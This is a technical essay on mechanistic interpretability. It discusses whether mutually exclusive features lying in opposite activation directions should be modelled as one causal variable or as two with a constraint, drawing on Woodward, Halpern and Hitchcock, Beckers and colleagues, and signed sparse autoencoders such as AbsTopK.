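None of these changes alters which features exclude each other. If opposed directions encode exclusivity, the encoding depends heavily on how training scores errors. This dependence is compatible with the encoding view, since a network need not represent a fact that doesn't help with its task. But nobody can infer exclusivity from the geometry without knowing a good deal about the training objective.

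### How a by-product could still carry information

Why two feature directions became opposed doesn't determine how the rest of the network uses them. If French and German lie in opposite directions along one axis, a later neuron can use activity for one language as evidence against the other. This evidence is just as good if training opposed the directions only to save space. If the features are independent, though, the same arrangement can wrongly hide one of them when both are present.

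Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more broadly that the positions of feature directions matter. ("SAE" stands for sparse autoencoder.) Suppose someone rebuilt a network's activation space from a full list of its features and the inputs that activate each one, but placed the directions arbitrarily, at nearly right angles to one another. According to Apollo Research, the copy would contain less relevant information than the original and be less usable by a model. The main example is the days of the week, whose directions lie in order on a circle.

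This argument is weaker for antipodal pairs than for circles. Apollo Research argues against the claim that feature positions contain no important structure beyond correlations between features, but correlations are enough to explain why two mutually exclusive features point in opposite directions. Even an ordered circle may be a by-product of compression, since the month-like features that Prieto and colleagues studied formed one in a small autoencoder. Still, a by-product can be useful, and a network whose layers are all trained together may come to rely on one.

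Networks with more dimensions than features can help distinguish the two views. If opposed directions only save space, mutually exclusive features in such a network should be no more likely to lie 180° apart than 90° apart. If later layers benefit when one feature counts as evidence against the other, training should push exclusive features toward 180° apart, even though each could have its own dimension.

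## The proposal to merge the two features into one causal variable

Anyone who draws a causal graph of the network has to decide how many variables an antipodal pair needs, whether opposed directions encode exclusivity or only save space. One proposal is to use a single variable, because in the two-feature network F₁ = ReLU(h) and F₂ = ReLU(−h) are the positive and negative parts of one number, h. Similarly, "in credit by £50" and "overdrawn by £50" describe two possible values of a bank balance, and a model of how the bank treats its customers would normally have one variable for the balance.

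### Independent fixability

The main philosophical support for merging comes from independent fixability. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward says that a set of variables meets this condition if and only if independent interventions could set the variables to any combination of the values each can take individually.

The condition depends on what "could" means. Woodward counts a combination as possible if the assumed logical, mathematical and semantic relations among the variables, and certain structural or state-space relations, allow it. He does not count causal obstacles. In mechanics, for example, the state space allows every combination of positions and momenta for a collection of particles, so these variables satisfy the condition even if the dynamics rule some combinations out.

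Woodward wants the condition because a cause and its effect must be distinct, and the usual tests of distinctness work badly for variables. He takes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who denied that speaking could cause speaking loudly. Suppose one variable records whether someone says hello and another records whether they say hello loudly. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so the variables fail the condition. We can tell this without deciding whether one is a "part" of the other.

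Part–whole tests can also exclude real causes. Ion channels are parts of a nerve cell's membrane, but the voltage across the membrane affects how well the channels conduct. Hodgkin and Huxley showed this with a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen level regardless of the channels' state. Other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady. Since experimenters can set the voltage and the channels' state independently, Woodward counts them as distinct variables.

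He presents the condition as a first pass, and it relies on a prior notion of possibility that it doesn't explain. The condition identifies which variables are distinct enough to cause one another, so if F₁ and F₂ fail it, neither can cause the other. But a graph could still contain both as functions of h, so the case for merging them needs a further premise.

### Equations for a combination that cannot occur

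*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses a formal definition of a causal model in which each variable has a fixed range of values and each equation must return a result for every combination of the other variables' values. A model with F₁ and F₂ as separate on-off variables therefore needs a result for the case where both are on.

Suppose a later output Y is 1 when the text is in French or German, and 0 otherwise. Two equations fit this description:

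Y = max(F₁, F₂)

Y = F₁ + F₂ − 2F₁F₂

The two equations agree when at most one feature is on. When both are on, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. No value of h turns both on, so no intervention on the hidden layer can show which equation is right. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations. Here the world doesn't determine the result for one of the four cases, the one where both features are on, so the modeller has to make it up.

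A single variable V equals 1 for French, −1 for German and 0 for neither. The equation is then Y = |V|, and a researcher can check all three cases.

The rules for choosing variables support the same conclusion. Values of one variable must exclude each other, and different variables must be distinct. McDonald observes that both rules depend on whether two properties could occur together. If they could, they belong in different variables; if not, they are candidates for values of one variable.

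These rules leave room for judgement. Halpern and Hitchcock consider the choice of variables partly subjective, but think a modeller should be able to justify it. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern calls the existing rules of thumb "certainly not definitive".

### What the two variables stand for

F₁ and F₂ fail the condition because h can't be 1 and −1 at once. This argument holds only if the directions are exactly opposite.

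The result can change if the variables stand for properties of the input. "Contains French" and "contains German" satisfy the condition because bilingual texts are possible, even if the training data include none. "Entirely in French" and "entirely in German" fail it, this time because of what they mean.

A third case is easy to confuse with the first. Suppose the next layer has one neuron that computes ReLU(h) and another that computes ReLU(−h). The formulas are the same as for F₁ and F₂, but F₁ and F₂ are just descriptions of h, whereas the neurons are separate parts of the network that h affects. A researcher can therefore overwrite both neurons with 1. The network would never produce that state by itself, but this is a causal limit, and independent fixability ignores causal limits.

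| What the two variables stand for | Can both be 1? | Independently fixable? |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains French; the text contains German | Yes, in a bilingual text | Yes |
| The text is entirely in French; entirely in German | No, because of what the words mean | No |
| A photograph shows a camel; it shows a snowplough | Yes, even if no training image shows both | Yes |
| ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), as descriptions of h | No, for mathematical reasons | No |
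| Two later neurons that compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) | Yes, if a researcher overwrites them | Yes |

A node labelled "French" in a causal graph of a language model could stand for several of these things, so people who disagree about whether to merge it with "German" may have different variables in mind.

Whether two states exclude each other also depends on what the modeller treats as fixed. McDonald's example is a train that can reach a station by either of two tracks. If there is only one train, it can't occupy both tracks at once, so "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" exclude each other. If there could have been a second train, they are distinct. This choice affects what counts as a cause. If the number of trains is fixed, switching the train to the right-hand track did not cause its arrival, since it would have arrived anyway. If the number can vary, the standard analysis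 counts the switching as a cause, which most people find odd.

In a neural network, the weights play a similar role to the number of trains. F₁ and F₂ can't both be on while the weights are fixed, but they can if a researcher retrains the network or rotates one feature's direction. A causal graph normally describes one trained network with fixed weights, which favours merging the features into one variable. A study that compares networks with different weights might need two.

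### Signed and categorical variables

For an antipodal pair, the merged variable has three values: positive for the first feature, negative for the second and zero for neither. If a feature's strength matters, the variable can be h itself.

The merged variable V must keep its zero value, which represents "neither". A variable's values must cover all the possibilities as well as exclude each other, and a text in English is in neither French nor German. Leaving out "neither" also distorts causal claims. Suppose the network flags texts in French or German for translation, and a particular text is in French. If German is the only alternative, the language seems to make no difference, because the flag would be on either way. But setting V to 0 turns the flag off, so it does make a difference that the text is in French rather than in neither language.

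However, V = 0 can be ambiguous, because it can come from an input with neither feature or from one with both at equal strength. Dong illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical trial that sets patients' total cholesterol to a medium level. Different mixtures of LDL and HDL can produce that level, and they have different effects on heart disease, so the trial can't identify a single effect of total cholesterol.

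The source makes no difference to any later computation that depends on the input only through h. For such computations, the merged variable meets a requirement that Woodward places on summary variables. Once the temperature of a gas is fixed, for example, further detail about the molecules must make no difference to the effect. But if another dimension counts the languages in a text, a bilingual text and an English one could have the same h and still lead to different outputs. A researcher who sets V to 0 by changing the input could then get either output. These texts illustrate Dong's argument that an intervention is well-defined only relative to a particular effect. V may be a suitable cause of one output but not of another.

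For a set of n mutually exclusive features, the natural replacement is a categorical variable with n + 1 values, one for each feature and one for "none". If every input contains exactly one of the features, "none" is unnecessary. For example, twelve on-off variables for the months of the year have 4,096 joint settings, while a single categorical variable with "none" has 13, and setting it to "April" automatically removes "March".

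The mathematical argument for merging is weaker for larger sets, though. Suppose three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, and readouts with zero bias. The three directions sum to zero, so the three readouts can never all be positive, but any two can. For example, the activation h = −2w₃ gives readouts of 1, 1 and 0. The layer can produce seven of the eight on-off patterns, while a categorical variable allows only four. Negative biases don't remove the extra patterns, because a large enough activation overcomes them. The case for merging these three features therefore has to rest on the inputs never turning on two of them at once.

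### Sparse autoencoders with signed activations

Some interpretability tools already treat opposed features as one variable. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) starts from the idea that many concepts have two opposing sides, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. It cites work by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) on the linear representation hypothesis, in which the sign of a single coefficient can indicate whether the next word should be "king" or "queen". That choice arises only when the context involves a monarch, so a variable for the contrast also needs something like a "neither" value.

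Standard sparse autoencoders need two entries for such a contrast because their activations are nonnegative. A common design, TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps the k activations furthest from zero, with their signs. If the encoder computes (3, −5, 1, 0.5) and k is 2, TopK keeps the 3 and the 1, while AbsTopK keeps the 3 and the −5. AbsTopK sets every other entry to zero, so an entry can still represent "neither".

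A nonnegative dictionary with twice as many entries, one for each direction, could represent everything the signed one does, but it would also allow some redundant settings. For example, activations of 3 and 2 on two opposite entries rebuild the same vector as activations of 1 and 0. The signed dictionary has only one setting for that vector, and merging the two features into one variable is meant to remove the same redundancy.

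Zhu and colleagues trained signed and unsigned autoencoders on two layers from each of four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. As an illustration, they fed in pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman", and one signed feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

The most relevant of their larger tests concerns spurious correlations. The experimenters train a classifier on a biased set of biographies, in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then switch off selected dictionary entries to stop the classifier from relying on gender. The score measures how well this works on balanced data. AbsTopK scored best in all eight combinations of model and layer, averaging 0.25, against 0.19 for TopK and 0.21 for JumpReLU, another unsigned design. It also scored best in all eight combinations on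 targeted probe perturbation, a related test of whether switching off entries affects only the intended concept.

The results were less uniform on the other tasks. In sparse probing, which tests whether a few entries are enough to identify a concept, AbsTopK ranked first in six of the eight settings and last in the other two.

Zhu and colleagues also used the features to steer models towards refusing harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. A simpler supervised method, which takes the difference between the average activations of two labelled groups, reached 80.6 on HarmBench at the same layer and slightly outperformed AbsTopK in the other three settings.

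These results show that signed features can be useful, but they are weaker evidence that opposed features form one concept. Switching off one signed entry removes both its positive and negative sides, so the signed method may remove more with the same number of changes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that allowing negative activations effectively doubles a dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. A fairer test would compare AbsTopK with a nonnegative dictionary twice its size, and count each pair of opposite entries as one when switching them off.

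The improvement in reconstruction has also been inconsistent across studies. Zhu and colleagues reported lower reconstruction error for AbsTopK in most of their settings. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK in the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. If most features came in opposed pairs, a signed dictionary should reconstruct activations better fairly consistently, so the mixed results are some reason to doubt that most features are paired this way.

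*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses two learned thresholds for each entry, one for positive values and one for negative ones, and everything between them counts as zero. The number of active entries can therefore vary from one token to the next, whereas AbsTopK fixes it in advance. This rule is closer to the three-valued variable because each entry has its own range for "neither", which doesn't depend on how strongly other entries respond.

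The number of variables in a graph can thus depend on which autoencoder a researcher uses. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, defends choosing variables partly on practical grounds, such as the limits of available measurements and modelling techniques. That seems a reasonable defence of using one signed entry when a researcher has no other way to study the network, but it wouldn't show that the network itself treats the two features as a contrast.

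### Objections to merging

Unrelated features can end up on the same axis. The toy models represented independent features as opposite directions, which fit more features into the same number of dimensions. A merged variable for such a pair might have "mentions a camel" at one end and "is written in French" at the other. This looks like an arbitrary combination of two features that a good causal model would keep separate.

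The merged variable V still describes the hidden layer accurately. If a French text about camels activates both features equally, h is 0 and the later layers recover neither. A graph that goes through V predicts this failure, while a graph with two separate on-off variables at the hidden layer would wrongly predict that the later layers recover both. Keeping x₁ and x₂ as separate input variables, both with arrows into V, avoids the mistake of inferring from the shared axis that the two features are opposites in meaning.

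Another objection, that the two sides may have separate effects, doesn't rule out merging them, because one variable can have different effects in different parts of its range. For example, a thermostat may turn on a heater when the temperature is below 18 °C and an air conditioner when it is above 24 °C. Similarly, a single language variable could raise the probability of French words on its French side and trigger some unrelated computation on its German side.

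Merging hides some structure here, because a graph with arrows from V to both effects doesn't show that each effect responds to only one side. If the network has separate neurons for the two sides, the modeller can add them between V and the effects. These neurons are legitimate variables because researchers can overwrite them independently. The graph then has two variables for the inputs, one for the hidden layer and two for the later neurons.

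Merging also has to be done layer by layer, because two features could be opposed in one layer and perpendicular in the next if the network has some way of separating them. A single "French–German" variable for the whole network would then misrepresent the later layer, where a researcher could turn both features on at once.

The most serious difficulty with the proposal is that variables can fail independent fixability without having to be merged. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) himself applies an interventionist framework to variables that can't vary freely. His cases involve supervenience, where a higher-level property can't change without some change in the properties that realise it. He argues that the standard arguments against higher-level causes make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. This suggests that we could keep F₁ and F₂ as separate variables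 and not ask what would happen if one changed while the other stayed at an incompatible value. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock's causal models with constraints make this option precise.

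## The proposal to keep both features and state the constraint

Beckers and colleagues say their causal models with constraints in many ways formalize Woodward's informal suggestion about variables that can't vary freely. In these models, the modeller keeps both variables and specifies which combinations of values can occur.

### How a causal model with constraints works

A model of this kind has three parts:

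- The *signature* lists the variables and the values that each can take. The model takes the values of *exogenous* variables as given. The other variables are *endogenous*.
- The *equations* determine the values of endogenous variables. A standard causal model needs an equation for every endogenous variable, but a model with constraints can leave some out.
- The *permitted states* are the assignments of values to all the variables that satisfy the constraints.

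An intervention replaces the equations for the variables it sets, as in a standard model. A solution is any permitted state that satisfies all the resulting equations. The claim "if X were 1, Y would be 1" is true if Y is 1 in every solution to the model with X set to 1.

In the full cholesterol example, diet determines LDL, HDL and a third kind of cholesterol, VLDL, through equations. Total cholesterol has no equation, but a constraint makes it equal to the sum of the three. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 120, an HDL of 50 and a VLDL of 30, for a total of 200. Raising LDL to 140 raises the total to 220. But setting the total to 220 directly leaves the model with no solution, because the equations still give the three parts values that add up to 200.

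The remedy is to *disconnect* a variable, which means deleting its equation without replacing it. The constraint then determines the variable's value as far as possible. If the modeller sets the total to 220 and disconnects LDL, LDL becomes 140, while disconnecting HDL instead makes HDL 70. The two interventions have opposite effects on the patient's arteries, because LDL contributes to plaque and HDL helps clear it.

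If the modeller disconnects all three, they can take any values that add up to 220. This is an *ambiguous* intervention, an idea from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of HDL and LDL is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is high and 0.8 if LDL is high. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to "medium" could lower or raise the risk.

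Spirtes and Scheines suggest that a researcher could report both figures, assign a probability to each way of reaching the medium level, or answer "can't tell". A randomised trial would produce a single figure without showing that the figure depended on how the experimenters had changed the total.

Disconnection can also specify how someone carries out an intervention. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a point that has coordinates x and y, a distance from the origin and an angle. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), so its distance is 5, and someone sets x to 4. The modeller keeps the equation for one of the other three quantities and disconnects the remaining two. If y keeps its equation, the point moves sideways to (4, 4). If the angle does, the point moves outward to about (4, 5.3), and if the distance does, the point rotates to (4, 3).

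### A constraint for the antipodal pair

Let A and B indicate whether a hidden layer represents French and German, respectively, and suppose these two features have opposite directions. Let x₁ and x₂ indicate whether the text contains French and German, and let Y be a later output that flags texts for translation. All five are on-off variables.

A = x₁(1 − x₂)

B = x₂(1 − x₁)

Y = max(A, B)

Constraint: A and B are not both 1.

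The equations for A and B are on-off versions of the ReLU readouts. For a bilingual text, these equations set both features to 0, as in the network. With the simpler equations A = x₁ and B = x₂, the model would have no solution for a bilingual text. The ReLU-based equations never violate the constraint by themselves, so the constraint matters only when someone intervenes on A or B.

Suppose the text is in German, so B is 1, and a researcher sets A to 1. B's equation doesn't contain A, so B stays at 1. The constraint forbids A and B from both being 1, so the model has no solution. Every claim about the effects of the intervention is then vacuously true, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room without unicorns. This includes both the claim that Y would be 1 and the claim that Y would be 0.

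This can mislead anyone who checks only the claim that interests them. Beckers and colleagues give an example with one variable for temperature in Celsius and another for Fahrenheit, where a patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C (104 °F) or above. The temperature is 35 °C, and someone sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104. The Celsius variable keeps its equation and stays at 35, so there is no solution, and the claim that the patient would not get heatstroke counts as true. If the modeller disconnects the Celsius variable from its equation, it rises to 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. A researcher should check that an intervention has a solution before relying on claims about its effects.

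In the language model, the researcher can disconnect B and then set A to 1. The constraint leaves only one possible value for B, so the result is A = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1.

Turning a feature off is less straightforward. Suppose the text is in French and the researcher sets A to 0. If B keeps its equation, B stays at 0 and the layer represents neither language. If the researcher disconnects B, it can be either 0 or 1, and the intervention is ambiguous. The same choice arises in the network. French has a reading of zero whenever h is zero or negative, so "remove French" might mean "represent neither language" or "represent German".

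The constraint also removes the need to choose between Y = max(A, B) and Y = A + B − 2AB. They differ only when both features are on, which the constraint forbids, so they make the same predictions for every permitted state.

Beckers and colleagues also propose using constraints to combine causal models from teams that describe the same system with different variables. For example, one team's sparse autoencoder might have separate entries for French (A) and German (B), while another's has a single signed entry (V). A combined model could contain all three variables, with the constraint V = A − B.

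One drawback is that the framework accepts any set of permitted states, so the modeller has to justify the constraint separately. A modeller could forbid "camel and snowplough" as easily as "A and B", even though a photograph could show both a camel and a snowplough. The constraint may also hold only approximately, since the directions in a trained network are rarely exact opposites. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a later version could accept states within a small distance of a permitted one.

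### Adding a direction and setting a feature

Researchers often turn on a feature by adding its direction to the activations. With an antipodal pair, this isn't the same as setting the feature to 1. For example, a German text has h = −1, so adding 1 in the French direction only brings h to 0.

| Operation on a German text | h | A (French) | B (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the French direction once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
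| Add the French direction twice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disconnect B and set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the French direction once removes German without turning on French. It has the same effect on h as changing x₁ from 0 to 1, which would make the text bilingual. The causal model predicts the result correctly if the researcher treats the addition as an intervention on x₁ rather than as setting A to 1.

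How much a researcher must add to set a feature depends on the current activation. In a wider layer, where h is a vector and the French direction w has length 1, the operation that sets the French reading to 1 is

h → h + (1 − w · h)w

This adds w once if neither language is present, twice if German is fully present, and 0.6 times if French already reads 0.4. Always adding w twice would instead give a French reading of 1 for a German text, 2 for an English one and 3 for a French one.

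In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) identify two properties that distinguish settings from other operations. Settings of different variables give the same result in either order. If two settings target the same variable, the later one erases the earlier one's effect. Additions don't have the second property, since adding w twice is different from adding it once.

The operations "set A to 1" and "set B to 1", each with the other feature disconnected, don't have the first property because their order matters. The layer represents German if a researcher sets A and then B, but French if the researcher sets B first. The operations behave like h = 1 and h = −1, which are two settings of one variable, and this supports merging A and B.

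The result of turning a feature off can depend on earlier interventions. Suppose a researcher turns French on in a German text and then turns it off by setting h to 0. The layer now represents neither language, because turning French on deleted German and turning French off didn't restore it. If the researcher had only turned French off, h would have stayed at −1, because French was already off. If A and B were separate variables in the usual sense, setting A a second time would erase every effect of the first setting.

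### Arrows, cycles and a common parent

Ordinary causal graphs can also represent exclusion, without a separate constraint. One option is an inhibitory arrow from A to B:

A = x₁

B = x₂(1 − A)

If a researcher sets A to 1 in a German text, B becomes 0, as it should. But if the researcher sets B to 1 in a French text, the intervention replaces B's equation and A stays at 1, so both features are on. If the arrow runs from B to A instead, the same problem occurs when the researcher sets A to 1 in a German text. For bilingual texts, the graph also wrongly predicts that the layer represents French when it represents neither language.

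An inhibitory arrow would be right if French activity suppressed German activity through a connection in the network. A researcher could then cut that connection and see both features active at once. An antipodal pair has no such connection, because both features are read from the same number.

A cycle treats the two features alike:

A = x₁(1 − B)

B = x₂(1 − A)

Setting either feature to 1 now turns the other off. However, the equations have two solutions for a bilingual text, one with only French and one with only German, and neither matches the network. Setting both features to 1 replaces both equations, so nothing prevents the forbidden state. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) describes the same problem with the ideal gas law. For a fixed amount of gas in a fixed volume, one equation gives the pressure in terms of the temperature, and another gives the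 temperature in terms of the pressure. If both are set at once, the model still has a solution, even when the values violate the law.

A cycle also suggests the wrong kind of process. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) shows that a cyclic model can describe the stable state a process reaches over time. That could suit a network whose units repeatedly influence one another, but the toy model computes h only once.

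In the remaining graph, the inputs x₁ and x₂ have arrows into h, and h is the common parent of two neurons in the next layer, N₁ = ReLU(h) and N₂ = ReLU(−h). A researcher can intervene on h or on the neurons, with different results.

| Graph | Bilingual text | Set French to 1 in a German text | Set both to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from A to B | French only | French only | Both on |
| Cycle | French only or German only | French only | Both on |
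| Constraint on A and B | Neither | No solution, or French only if B is disconnected | No solution |
| Common parent, setting h | Neither | French only | Impossible |
| Common parent, setting the neurons | Neither | Both on | Both on |

If the researcher sets N₁ to 1 in a German text, h stays at −1 and N₂ stays at 1, so both neurons are on. The constraint holds at the bottleneck, where h has to represent both features, but not after it.

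Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that has the same pair of readouts and outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. For the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons have the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

At most one of the two difference neurons can be positive for any input, and Geiger and colleagues merge them into a single variable that records which input is larger. But a researcher could overwrite both neurons with 2. The network would then output 6, which is neither of the inputs, and no value of the merged variable corresponds to this setting.

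The common-parent graph is right when N₁ and N₂ are separate neurons. If A and B are only descriptions of h, arrows from h to A and B would wrongly allow a researcher to set both to 1. A and B should instead have no equations, only the constraints A = ReLU(h) and B = ReLU(−h). Setting A to 1 in a German text then requires disconnecting h, just as setting the Fahrenheit temperature required disconnecting the Celsius one. The constraints force h = 1 and B = 0. A graph of the whole network can use arrows for the neurons and constraints for the descriptions.

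### Limiting which interventions count

Another way to keep both variables is to exclude some interventions from the model. Rubenstein and colleagues define a causal model to include a list of the interventions it covers. Their example is a room with two light bulbs, where someone can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch. The model covers removing either bulb, both or neither, but not turning a bulb on. A model of the antipodal pair could similarly omit the intervention that sets A = B = 1.

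*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) derives the list of allowed interventions from the relation between a detailed, low-level model and a simpler, high-level one. A high-level intervention is allowed if some low-level intervention leaves open exactly the same high-level states. For the antipodal pair, the low-level variable is h and the high-level variables are A and B. Setting h to 1, 0 or −1 corresponds to setting (A, B) to (1, 0), (0, 0) or (0, 1). Setting A alone isn't allowed, because it would have to leave B free to be 0 or 1, and no setting of h does that.

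Beckers and Halpern discuss a similar case with a 100 × 100 pixel grid. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500, and a researcher can set them only together. If a single variable counts the black pixels in both halves, every high-level intervention becomes possible.

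A merged variable for the antipodal pair would allow the same three settings as the restricted list, so for experiments on h, the choice between two variables and one is mostly notational. Keeping two names still has some value, because a researcher can hold B at 0, change A from 0 to 1, and ask whether A is a direct cause of a later output.

Geiger and colleagues limit interventions differently, by using *interchange interventions*. A researcher runs the network on one input, records some of its internal values, and inserts them while the network processes another input. An internal value has a high-level meaning only if some input produces it, and what it means depends on what the high-level model computes for that input.

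Bilingual texts cause a problem under this rule. Suppose the high-level model has variables A and B for "contains French" and "contains German". Then h = 0 should mean (A, B) = (0, 0) when it comes from an English text and (1, 1) when it comes from a bilingual one. Geiger and colleagues note that when two inputs produce the same internal value with different high-level meanings, the high-level model doesn't describe the network. The conflict disappears if the researcher removes bilingual texts from the inputs, so whether the two-variable model is correct can depend on which texts the researcher includes.

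The rule also doesn't always exclude the forbidden combination. Suppose a researcher aligns A with the neuron N₁ and B with N₂. A French text produces N₁ = 1, and a German text produces N₂ = 1. The researcher can take one value from each text and insert both, because the rule applies to each variable's values separately. If the researcher instead aligns both neurons with one high-level variable, the pair (1, 1) has no meaning, because no single input produces it.

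The main danger of limiting interventions is that it can make a model too easy to defend. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an earlier definition of transformation between models, two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other. This happens if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one possible set of background conditions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise warns that a short list of allowed interventions weakens the connection between high-level and low-level models.

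Beckers and Halpern derive the list from the relation between the two levels, which prevents a modeller from leaving out inconvenient interventions. This may not be enough, though. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which an abstraction meets Beckers and Halpern's definition but doesn't preserve the validity of the model's predictions about interventions.

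A model with constraints shows why an intervention is missing. A bare list of allowed interventions doesn't distinguish between an intervention that is mathematically impossible, one that the researcher's equipment can't perform, and one that nobody wanted to consider. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating disallowed interventions as ones without a solution, though they say a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful would be useful.

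### Constraints that some interventions break

In their *causal constraints models*, Blom and colleagues give each constraint, rather than the whole model, a list of the variables someone can intervene on while the constraint still holds. For example, supply equals demand in a simple market even if someone intervenes on either of them, but not if someone fixes the price. The ideal gas law holds under every intervention.

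This distinguishes the bottleneck from the next layer. If A and B are descriptions of h, they cannot both be 1 under any intervention. The next-layer neurons N₁ and N₂ are never both 1 when a researcher intervenes on the inputs or on h, but they can be when the researcher intervenes on either neuron.

However, the framework has no disconnection operation, so researchers can't directly specify which other variable should change when they set A. Blom and colleagues also acknowledge that their models don't yet have the intuitive graphs of standard causal models, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a causal graph.

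### What the forbidden setting could show

Excluding a setting may discard the most informative experiment. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that the interventions that set variables to fixed values are together enough to identify an entire causal model. Researchers don't usually restrict themselves to combinations that occur naturally. Spirtes and Scheines, for example, assume that an experimenter can set variables even to values that have zero probability in the population.

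The objection has no force at the bottleneck, because if the directions are exactly opposite, no activation represents both features and there is no experiment to lose. It is much stronger for the next layer. Suppose a later neuron promotes French words, and a researcher wants to know whether evidence for German counts against French. The neuron might compute either of these functions:

ReLU(N₁ − N₂)

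ReLU(N₁)

In the first function, German activity suppresses the French response, while in the second it has no effect. But N₁ and N₂ are never both positive without an intervention, so the two functions give the same output for every text and every value of h. If the researcher sets both neurons to 1, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1. A model that forbids this combination excludes the intervention that distinguishes the two functions.

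The result would support a claim about how the later neuron is wired, such as "German activity suppresses this neuron", but would not show that the wiring affects how the network handles any text. If the rest of the network were unchanged, replacing one function with the other would leave every output the same. The experiment also measures a response to activations that the network never produces by itself, which is a general problem with experiments outside the usual range of activations.

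## Is the joint state impossible or only costly to represent?

If two feature directions are exactly opposite, no activation represents both features. Directions in trained networks are usually not quite opposite, and three or more can't all be opposite one another. In these cases, "the network can't represent both" could mean that no possible activation represents both features, or only that the activation the network computes when both are present doesn't. The second claim is often true when the first is false.

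### Two directions at an angle

Suppose w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, so w₁ · w₂ = cos θ. Each readout is the dot product with the feature's own direction, followed by a ReLU, with zero bias. If both features are fully present, h = w₁ + w₂, and each feature has the reading

w₁ · h = 1 + cos θ

A longer activation can make up for a low reading. The shortest activation that reads both features as 1 points halfway between them, so it has the form h = a(w₁ + w₂). Each reading is then a(1 + cos θ), which equals 1 when a = 1/(1 + cos θ). Since w₁ + w₂ has length √(2 + 2 cos θ), the length of the activation is

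|h| = √(2 / (1 + cos θ))

A feature's reading is positive when h is less than 90° from its direction. In the plane of w₁ and w₂, both readings are positive inside a wedge of 180° − θ, so the share of the plane that reads as "both" is

(180° − θ) / 360°

In a wider layer, the same formula gives the share of all directions, because only the part of h in this plane affects the two readings.

| Angle θ | Reading of each feature when both are added | Length needed to read both as 1 | Share of the plane that reads as both |
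|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1.41 | 25% |
| 120° | 0.5 | 2.00 | 16.7% |
| 150° | 0.13 | 3.86 | 8.3% |
| 170° | 0.015 | 11.5 | 2.8% |
| 180° | 0 | none | 0% |

The joint state is impossible to represent only if the two feature directions are exactly opposite. At 170° apart, some activations still give positive readings for both features, but they are rare and need a large norm for both readings to be substantial. If the network represents the joint state by adding the two unit-length directions, each feature's reading is only 0.015, which a small amount of interference from other features could hide.

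One of the nearly opposite pairs in the toy network described earlier has a cosine of −0.9998, or an angle of about 178.9°. With zero bias, an activation would need a length of 100 for both features to read as 1, and about 0.3% of directions give positive readings for both. For most purposes this pair behaves like an exactly opposite pair, but a proof that relies on exact opposition doesn't apply to it.

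When two feature directions are 150° apart, reading both features as 1 requires adding each direction at 7.5 times full strength (a = 7.5). If feature values stop at 1, no input can do this, but a researcher can by overwriting the activation.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that the following test works for any number of features. To check a joint state, one reverses the direction of every feature that should be off, then takes all weighted averages of these reversed directions and the unchanged directions of the "on" features. The distance from the origin to the nearest average is the *margin*. This is the largest number m for which some activation of length 1 gives every "on" feature a pre-ReLU reading of at least m and every "off" feature a pre-ReLU reading of at most −m. If the origin is one of the averages, no activation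 produces the joint state.

For two features that should both be on, the averages form the line segment from w₁ to w₂. Its nearest point to the origin is the midpoint, at a distance of cos(θ/2), the reciprocal of the length in the table. At 180° the segment passes through the origin.

### What biases change

Suppose the two features in an antipodal pair have biases b₁ and b₂, so their readouts are ReLU(h + b₁) and ReLU(−h + b₂). Both readouts are positive when

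−b₁ < h < b₂

Some value of h satisfies this whenever b₁ + b₂ is positive, even if one bias is negative. For example, with b₁ = −0.1 and b₂ = 0.3, any h between 0.1 and 0.3 reads as both features.

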